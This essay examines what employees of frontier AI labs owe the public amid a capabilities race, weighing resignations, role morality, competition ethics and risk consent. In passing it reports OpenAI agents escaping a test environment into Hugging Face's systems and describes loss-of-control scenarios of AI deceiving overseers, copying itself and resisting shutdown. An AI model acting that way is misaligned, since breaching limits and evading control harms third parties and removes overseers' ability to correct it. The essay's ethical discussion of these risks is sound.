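# The moral duties of employees at frontier AI companies, and how safety missions erode

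## The companies, their missions and the choices open to staff

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and each says its purpose is to benefit humanity. Many of their employees also think the technology could end in catastrophe, and in September 2026 some senior ones said so in public. Jacob Coxon, who had researched training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees are more worried. Both men stayed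 at Anthropic when Coxon left, although they agreed with him in public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Outsiders found this hard to understand. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The same article warned that "10%" inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so the number deserves less weight than the worry behind it. Some critics doubt the worry too, and suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this charge alongside months of conversations with staff who sounded increasingly frightened.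 Hype probably explains some of the publicity, but it does not explain why the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey, years before Anthropic sold shares to the public, already gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly bad.

### Three founding purposes and one competition

Google DeepMind dates its start to 2010, as a lab for building general AI systems. An early DeepMind homepage, *Who We Are*, gave its mission as "Solve Intelligence". Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its labs, in 2023. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei led a group out of OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble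 for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The three companies made different promises. Anthropic's founders made safety the company's reason for existing, OpenAI's founders promised broad benefit and freedom from the profit motive, and DeepMind's early slogan described a scientific result. Anyone who accuses all three of betraying their missions therefore needs to make a separate case against each.

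An AI company that wants to stay at the front has to pay for more computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that, over any stretch of several years, AI has become more intelligent as developers trained it with more computing power. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it set up a company that could pay investors and employees a capped return. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. In November it raised about $107 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

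Investors on that scale want customers. By the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 nine months earlier. The labs also compete for the same few researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that pay for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Governments have a stake too. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

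Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would choose if no rival existed. Rivalry alone doesn't prove that companies are racing, since a company might build just as fast without rivals. Lab employees provide better evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace AI, meaning to deliberately limit how fast its capabilities advance. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. The signatories accept that no lab can slow down alone without losing too much ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, even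 though all of them would prefer that everyone held back.

### What the staff are afraid of

Engineers create a model by running a training process that repeatedly adjusts it, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed". Training can reward good conduct in the situations it covers, but nobody can be sure how the model will act outside them, and more capable models encounter more situations that training didn't cover.

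An incident in July 2026 illustrated this worry. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents obeyed the limit against manipulating people but broke others that were just as clearly within the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

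*Loss of control* is the same failure in a system too strong for people to correct, one that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report was more reassuring, finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarised it, they would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The safety report appeared in February, however, five months before the break-in.

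Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. If it speeds up, people will have less time to check each generation before it helps build the next. The process has begun, but it still depends on people. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, according to Fortune (2026), and people still chose the research priorities.

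The fear about *misuse* is that AI will help someone design a biological weapon, cripple a power grid or launch a devastating cyberattack. A model that faithfully obeys its users would help an attacker too, unless its developers have also trained it to refuse.

*Concentration of power* is the danger that outsiders hear least about. Pachocki worries that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. Experts can object, leak information or quit, so their employer has to keep them willing to do the work. Perfectly obedient AI would remove that check, so success at alignment could make this danger worse. The few people in control might well be the heads of a lab or a government.

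### Who does what

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* sorts the company's staff into research, policy, product and operations. The more important moral distinction is within research, between capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, and safety work, which makes them safer or better understood. Coxon had worked on how to train models, while Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, which partly explains who left and who stayed. However, Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

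Safety work can also advance a model's general capabilities, so someone who joins a lab to work only on safety can't be certain of doing only that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, is one of the main achievements of alignment research. It was also key to training the first AI assistants, and so to the business that now pays for larger models. Pachocki offers it as an example of how closely safety progress and general progress have gone together.

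Policy staff can work for or against safety regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, while Curi reports that the company later backed an auditing bill in California. Recruiters, lawyers and accountants don't work on the models, but Anthropic tells all its employees in its statement of values that "none of us are bystanders" when it comes to the mission. The company means this as encouragement, but an accountant who accepts it can't also disclaim all responsibility for the models.

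### What an employee can do

An employee with doubts has roughly seven options, and most people who act on their doubts combine several. The drawbacks below are typical, but they vary a great deal with seniority.

| Act | Cost to the employee | Can the employee undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | None at work | They can stop at any time, but finished work stays in the model |
| Object internally | Some goodwill | Almost entirely |
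| Refuse a task | Standing, perhaps the job | Mostly, while the job lasts |
| Speak publicly | Anything from nothing to the job | No |
| Report to an authority | Legal risk, if no law protects the report | Hardly, once officials act on it |
| Organise with colleagues | Spread across the group, heaviest for the organisers | They can drop out, though a published signature stays |
| Leave | Pay, future shares, access and inside knowledge | Sometimes |

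Speaking up is less risky at these companies than at most. Top researchers are scarce, and Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let them criticise rivals and comment on the AI race online. Staff can voice opinions fairly safely, but sharing internal documents is risky. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The scarcity of top researchers also does little to protect a recruiter or an office manager who wants to post the same opinions.

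Reporting concerns to an authority can be difficult. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. State legislatures have since begun to regulate such risks. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws condemned the labs' "rush to build" in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Still, an employee who believes that a company is taking a terrible risk lawfully may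 have no breach to report.

Employees can spread the risk of speaking out by organising. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which a former OpenAI employee announced in the week of Coxon's resignation, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments and asks those who stay how they will use their leverage, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). An employee risks almost nothing by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, as Amodei did in July, so outsiders learn little from the signature about what that employee would give up.

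Of the choices open to staff, leaving costs them the most money. Anthropic's stock-market listing was set to make paper millionaires of thousands of people, including administrative staff, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Companies usually hand over such shares in instalments, so a person who quits keeps those already received and loses the rest. They also lose their place in the meetings where the company makes decisions. But people who leave do sometimes return. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Where people go also matters. Benton left to evaluate AI systems independently, while Coxon's earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic kept his labour within the frontier labs.

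Employees can put off leaving for a year, but once they have left they can seldom go back and object. When there is plenty of time, that is a reason to try reversible acts first. But if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, waiting also carries a risk, because nobody can undo another year of work on more powerful models.

### Three questions that sound like one

Arguments about AI workers tend to slide between three questions: whether the company acted wrongly, whether the employee did wrong by contributing, and whether the employee is to blame. Coxon touched on two of them in a resignation post, charging that "neither company is acting responsibly" and asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

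Whether a company acts wrongly depends on the size of the risk it takes, the possible benefits, what rivals would do in its place, and whether the people exposed to the risk had any say. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. People can accept or reject that argument without knowing anything about a particular engineer.

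If a company acts wrongly, it doesn't follow that all its employees do. Some may be complicit, which means they are morally responsible for a wrong that someone else commits and to which they knowingly contribute. But a safety researcher may be making a bad enterprise less dangerous, as a medic may do no wrong by treating the wounded in an unjust war. An employee can also do wrong at a company whose overall conduct is defensible, for example by signing off a safety test she knows to be faulty. The argument that "it's happening anyway" bears on individual responsibility, since it concerns what difference one person's work makes.

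How much blame someone deserves also depends on what they knew, what else they could have done, and what they would have lost by doing it. A new graduate whose visa depends on the job, and whose managers insist that the safeguards work, might do wrong but deserve very little blame. Senior staff cannot plead ignorance in the same way. If Marks is right that worry rises with rank, the people with the most say over what a lab builds also best understand the danger. They also have the best chance of changing the company from inside, and a senior researcher who succeeds may have done nothing wrong.

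## The view that staff may simply do their jobs

An engineer who trains models well but has no plans to reform the company can still defend herself in four ways. She can appeal to her role, to the rules of competition, to the authority of elected governments, or to doubts about the danger. Many would add that someone else would do the work if she didn't, but these defences don't depend on that.

### Keeping to the role

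Role morality is the idea that a job can permit or require acts that would be wrong for someone outside it. Defence lawyers are the usual example. They try to get their clients acquitted, guilty ones included, and most people think the courts work better for it. For an AI engineer the argument runs:

1. A large enterprise does better when each person concentrates on one part of it than when everybody tries to weigh everything.
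2. If so, a person may leave aside whatever other people have the job of weighing.
3. An engineer's job is to make models work, while safety teams, executives and lawmakers have the job of weighing the dangers.
4. So an engineer may make models work without weighing the dangers.

This view has a good deal of truth in it. If every engineer reconsidered the risk of human extinction before fixing a bug, the lab would get nothing done, including safety research. Most engineers also know less about biological weapons than the colleagues who test models for that risk, and would be foolish to trust their own judgement over a specialist's.

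In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) argues against the step from 1 to 2. He points out that society may benefit when people hold conflicting beliefs, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. Similarly, a system can benefit from narrow-minded participants without giving any of them a reason to be narrow-minded. He also asks how the partial efforts are supposed to add up to something good, and whether the conditions for that hold.

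Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where people swindle their neighbours and dump toxic waste beside them for personal gain. In Roland, the country next door, people do the same things on one another's behalf, as agents, lawyers and lobbyists. They take pride in serving their clients faithfully, but people still end up living next to toxic waste.

His most famous case, first published as *Professional Detachment* (1995), is the real one of Charles-Henri Sanson, executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. Sanson kept the job through the Revolution and killed for each faction in turn, often beheading people who had recently given him orders. Applbaum builds the best defence he can for Sanson and sets it against the objections of a critic, Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, follow the exchange step by step.

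Sanson, an executioner, argues that if he chose which sentences to carry out, his private opinions would replace the rule of law. He concludes that he must kill even the innocent if a proper court has condemned them. He warns that without him there would be vigilantes. He says he isn't a blind instrument, because he would quit if the state became so unstable that his work no longer kept order. Mercier replies that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. He adds that a good man shouldn't take a job that only a bad man can do well.

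A lab engineer has a weaker defense than Sanson. A court had condemned the people he killed, but nobody has tried or even consulted the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Sanson could also argue that an executioner who chooses whom to execute becomes a hired assassin, because he then kills only the people he personally condemns. An engineer who turns down one project doesn't make the rest of her work any worse. Sanson also accepts that he has to judge whether his role is worthy, even if he then stops judging each act. By the same reasoning, an engineer still has to judge whether building frontier models in a race is a worthy job, so appealing to her role doesn't spare her that question.

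An engineer can reply that she needs no special permission from her role. Applbaum is concerned with people who deceive, coerce or kill and then cite their profession as a justification, whereas she writes code, which nobody thinks is wrong in itself. This is a good reply if the code is reasonably safe. But a private citizen who exposed her neighbours to a one-in-ten chance of death would need a strong justification, even if she did it by writing code. The role defence therefore works best for engineers who have good grounds to think the risk is small, and they hardly need it because their work would probably be permissible anyway.

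### Competition as a system that works

Another defence compares the labs to rival firms in any healthy market:

1. When firms compete hard under good rules, the public gets better and cheaper products, though no firm aims at the public good.
2. The system works only if each firm really tries to win.
3. AI companies compete under rules of this kind.
4. So an engineer may help her company win, and the people who make the rules answer for the overall result.

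Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) gives the most careful philosophical account of why competition might excuse people from some ordinary duties. It also implies that competitors who would all like to stop competing shouldn't necessarily do so, which answers critics who complain that the AI labs are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations in a price war are in a prisoner's dilemma too, since both would earn more if neither cut its prices. Society deliberately uses competition law to stop them from agreeing on this, because drivers gain more from the price war than the stations lose.

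Heath judges competition by its effects on everyone else. In 1994, producers of Hungarian paprika were grinding up old paint, much of it lead-based, to improve the colour of the spice. Once some did it, others had to follow to keep their customers, and officials eventually had to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves. The producers who added paint wanted to outsell their rivals, just as honest spice merchants do. Heath concludes that good rules, rather than good motives, keep competition healthy.

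Heath derives five duties for firms. They must not exploit market failures, cheat, game the rules, or oppose new rules that would correct a market failure, and they must behave well even when rivals don't. Exploiting a market failure includes shifting costs onto outsiders, and Heath explicitly counts threats to safety among those costs. The duties apply even where breaching them would be legal, since he considers the law too imprecise to catch every abuse.

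Heath's theory is hard to use in defense of the AI race, because it forbids firms to profit by imposing risks on others without compensating them. A lab that accepts a higher chance of catastrophe to stay ahead keeps the revenue, while the risk falls on about eight billion people, most of whom aren't its customers and none of whom it compensates.

Lawsuits can sometimes force a company to pay for such risks, but only up to what it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls firms "judgment-proof" if they lack the assets to cover the harm they might cause, and so have less reason to be careful. He also finds that the race for market share distorts how frontier developers spend their research money. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company and so has an interest in the matter, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but no insurer could compensate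 the victims of an extinction.

One reply for a defender is that an engineer can perhaps leave these duties to her bosses, since Heath writes mainly about firms and managers and expects cooperation and loyalty inside a firm. But Heath describes loyalty as a duty to advance the employer's *legitimate* interests, and no employer has a legitimate interest in dumping risk on strangers.

Her better argument is that a company that held back would lose ground to rivals. Heath agrees that this pressure is real and would probably stop any corporation from meeting all his standards in the near term. But he thinks that what rivals do can at most excuse a wrong, never justify it. An excuse would still reduce how much blame she deserves.

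A defender of this view could also reject Heath's standards. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue argue that his approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in real, imperfect markets, and that it fails to rule out significant harms even in perfect ones. If they are right, a lab could follow all of Heath's rules and still do serious damage, which should worry the defender more than it comforts her.

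### Who referees the race

The competition defence also depends on somebody enforcing the rules. In early December 2026, no US federal statute did this for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, the FRONTIER Act would prescribe the least, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

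The White House had moved faster than Congress. Its officials had up to 30 days' access to some advanced models to review them before release. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described the arrangement as voluntary and reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An administration can put real pressure on a company with such policies, but it can drop them as quickly as it adopted them, and outsiders can't check whether officials are following an unpublished framework.

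Some binding law exists. Saxena lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, though each company writes its own plan. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they create. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine them or order a model off the European market.

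These laws regulate the race to some extent, but none of them limits how fast a company may build more capable models. A defender can fairly say that law always lags behind technology, and that nobody blames the early car makers' mechanics for the lack of seat-belt laws. Heath would answer that firms owe the most restraint where the law has gaps. He uses seat belts as an example himself, because American car makers lobbied against making them compulsory.

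### Leaving it to elected governments

A third defence concerns who has the right to decide:

1. In a democracy, elected governments should decide which dangerous technologies to allow and how to use them.
2. Governments have allowed the frontier companies to keep building.
3. An engineer who holds back her work because she disagrees is putting her own judgement above the voters'.
4. So she may do the work, and perhaps she should.

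OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman put a version of this view to his staff in March 2026, days after the company announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He said employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. The Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its views on whether particular military actions were good ideas, NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reported.

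Semafor traced his position to a belief that a democratically elected government ranks above "unelected private companies". Altman wrote that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government. The fear is reasonable, because a few unelected people who controlled the strongest AI and ignored the state would be dangerous even if they meant well.

But Altman was talking about what an army does with a product it has bought. Extending his point to what a company chooses to build needs a further argument. No government has ordered the labs to race. Governments only permit it, so an employee who declines to take part isn't overriding anyone's decision, just as a chemist who won't work for a distillery isn't defying the electorate because distilling whisky is legal.

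It's also debatable whether governments have decided. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the day before that AI legislation can't be rushed. A defender can take this as a decision, since an elected president heard the warning and rejected it. But the same article names Altman among the AI leaders who had just called for a slower pace, so they did not think that official permission settled the matter. Also, most of the people a catastrophe would kill can't vote in American elections.

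Applbaum asks a similar question about British civil servants, who often say that they must carry out policy whatever they think of it. He argues that they have to judge for themselves whether a policy is just and legitimate, and that this will sometimes justify disobedience. If public officials can't leave that judgment to the voters, employees of a private company can hardly leave it to their employer.

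The defence does count against some ways of resisting. An engineer who secretly weakened a model to slow her company down, or used it to force a policy on the government, would take a decision away from people entitled to make it. Resigning doesn't do that, and neither does telling legislators what she knows. Legislators can't decide sensibly unless people tell them such things.

### Large benefits and a doubtful catastrophe

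An engineer may also think that her frightened colleagues are simply wrong:

1. Advanced AI will probably bring very large benefits.
2. The case for catastrophe rests on doubtful assumptions.
3. People may help to build something if its expected benefits far outweigh its expected harms.
4. So she may help to build advanced AI.

She can find support in Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), although it sets out a research programme and doesn't discuss what employees owe anyone. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society feels the effects. AI may well accelerate drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics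 make the same mistake of supposing that a superintelligence would remove all such obstacles. Two of them had argued similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. Models have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

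An engineer who cites Kapoor and colleagues only for the bottlenecks leaves out part of their position. They also say that institutions need serious reform, and they want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They think society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected part and should become central. They grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

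The bottlenecks also don't delay every danger. Hospitals take years to adopt a new tool, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt anything, and an attacker with a capable model may not have to wait long either.

The degree of doubt also matters. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million. A person can therefore think the catastrophe very unlikely and still be wrong to ignore it. An engineer who privately agrees with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't use this defence, even if many other people are sceptical.

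Philosophers will disagree about premise 3 as well. Applbaum concedes that if morality is just adding up benefits and burdens, there is no deep objection to a system whose benefits offset its burdens. But he rejects that view and thinks that people who impose a burden owe each person who bears it a reason she could reasonably accept. The fact that others will gain is rarely such a reason, in his view. A defender can answer that almost everyone stands to gain from better medicine, including the people at risk.

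She can also argue that moving quickly saves lives. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from disease. If AI cured most diseases, and the race brought the cures forward by a couple of years, it could save tens of millions of lives. But this argument gets weaker the more she relies on the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe to explain why catastrophe is unlikely. If clinical trials and slow-moving organisations determine when patients get new drugs, finishing a model a year earlier may bring a cure forward by much less than a year.

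## The view that staff should refuse the work or leave

Jacob Coxon resigned because he thinks no company should be racing to build AI that improves itself, however careful its staff are. He argued this in a short post on X and several interviews. He doesn't deny that AI is useful. He barely mentioned some of the reasons other critics of the labs have given for refusing the work.

### What Coxon said and didn't say

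Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he helped build GPT-4o at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and left after four months.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post in full. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In his view, anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry needs "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better way. He was optimistic about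 one alternative, an agreement among US labs on a slower pace, because he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made it easier to reach. He added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he had no misconduct to report. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He found its safety efforts earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared what Anthropic would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".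 But he objected to its joining the race at all. Being careful doesn't answer that objection, just as a surgeon's skill and care don't justify operating on someone who hasn't agreed to surgery.

Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company before its stock-market listing. But he kept his OpenAI shares. In November, the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him why, and he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, and it is fair to tease him for keeping the OpenAI ones, but neither choice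 is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Coxon urged lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to train a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He then asked if they would "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning. Nolan overstated this appeal when he described Coxon as calling on other employees to follow his lead. By November, Coxon wasn't sure that he should have resigned. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back.

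People can quit because they think the work is wrong, or because they hope that quitting will change something. Coxon began with the first reason, saying "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," and decided only later that a public resignation could be useful. His doubts in November concern the second reason. An employee who thinks her work is wrong should stop doing it even if nobody notices, but one who hopes to change the company has to compare what she could achieve by leaving with what she could achieve by staying.

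### A warning with little to act on

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that Coxon gave the public and regulators nothing they could easily use. Coxon pointed to no project to shut down and no leader who should step down, and he published no emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such generalities would raise public fear and lead to "terrible policy".

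Coxon responded by telling TIME that people only had to look at what the chief executives say in public, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). This is a reasonable answer to the demand for proof, since he was objecting to something the companies do openly. The criticism that he proposed nothing is also a little unfair, as the post mentions pacing agreements and a temporary ban. In November he made a more specific demand, that Anthropic refuse to start recursive self-improvement.

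But Forlini is right that a regulator would have learned little from Coxon. He predicted that a racing company would skip steps in its oversight of AI, and an official who wanted to prevent this would need to know which steps, and who could decide to skip them. Coxon had worked at two labs and could have explained much of this without leaking a document. Forlini does see one advantage in his vagueness, since other researchers may now find it easier to say they are uneasy without having to prove a case. Her objection, though, is to how he warned people. An employee who thinks their work endangers others may stop doing it without first working out what laws to propose.

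### Gambling with other people's lives

Coxon never set out his moral argument in steps, but his phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests one:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious chance of death unless they have agreed to it.
2. By racing towards self-improving AI, the frontier companies expose everyone to a serious chance of death.
3. Hardly anyone outside the companies has agreed to this.
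4. If a company may not do something, its employees may not knowingly help to do it.
5. So employees whose work creates the danger should stop doing that work.

The first premise is too strict. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking their permission. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a better rule, which allows people to expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Most people who could be hit by a car also travel in one or eat food that lorries deliver, and they can vote for politicians who will lower the speed limit.

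Frontier AI is less likely to pass. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person has roughly a 0.15% chance of dying in one over a decade. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for AI is over sixty times as high. A defender can reply that AI would work to everyone's advantage if it cured most diseases, but people would differ on whether the gamble was worth taking. A seventy-year-old with cancer might gladly accept a one-in-ten chance of death in return for a likely cure, while her healthy granddaughter might refuse. In ordinary medicine each of them decides for herself, whereas a company that risks killing everybody makes the choice for both.

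A sceptic will deny that the danger is serious. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower than Hubinger does, some at effectively zero. Others put it much higher. The Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to sensibly rely on a single one.

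However, deep disagreement about a danger is seldom a reason to go ahead. If engineers couldn't agree whether a bridge had a 1% or a 50% chance of collapsing, the city wouldn't open it to traffic. The people closest to the problem also admit they haven't solved it. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, and Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan.

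If the models of 2026 can't cause an extinction, as Coxon's remark suggests, an engineer who improves one isn't yet exposing anybody to that danger, and she can fairly say that the argument applies to some later project. But current models help to build later ones, and Coxon fears that self-improvement could compress decades of AI research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. If so, an engineer who waits for a clearly dangerous project may have only a few weeks to refuse it.

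Her best course might then be to refuse a particular kind of work and keep her job. For example, she could decline to automate AI research while still making the company's existing products more reliable. Coxon's demand was similarly limited, since he asked Anthropic to refuse recursive self-improvement but didn't ask it to stop selling chatbots.

Anthropic's staff can answer that a less careful company would create the same danger without them. Coxon doesn't rule this out, but he says they would have to be extraordinarily sure of it, and he suspects that fear of rivals distorts their judgement. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

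The argument from risk applies most clearly to capabilities researchers, because they make the models more powerful. It applies less directly to the recruiters who hire them, and hardly at all to a cook in the staff canteen. A safety researcher can say that she is reducing the danger, and she is right unless her results also make the models more capable.

This makes Coxon's own case puzzling. He had moved from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, so on this argument he had already stopped doing the wrongful work. He said the change didn't lift his "feeling of impending doom". That feeling doesn't show that safety researchers should leave too, but other critics have given reasons why they should.

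### What the job does to the people who take it

Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, warns people who hope to reform a lab from within that its money, its status and their colleagues will change their judgement. *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds a worry about the company's side of the bargain, which is that safety work at a lab ends up excusing further scaling, meaning the training of ever larger models. Together they give an argument aimed squarely at safety staff:

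1. People tend to adopt beliefs that suit their income and their friends.
2. A frontier lab offers great wealth, high status and clever colleagues who mostly think the company should carry on.
3. So a safety researcher who joins one will probably come to judge it too kindly, without noticing the change.
4. Meanwhile, the company can cite her research as a reason why it is safe to train the next model.
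5. So she should stay away, or leave while she can still judge the company fairly.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and resigned in February 2026, described this sort of pressure. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. But Sharma noticed the pressure and left, so his judgement seems to have survived it. Similarly, Coxon liked the money enough to keep his OpenAI shares for two months after he resigned, but owning them didn't stop him from saying publicly that OpenAI was irresponsible.

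Marks's observation that more senior staff are more worried is the best evidence against Elmore. Senior staff have usually been at the company longest and own the most shares. If wealth and status made people complacent, they should be the least worried.

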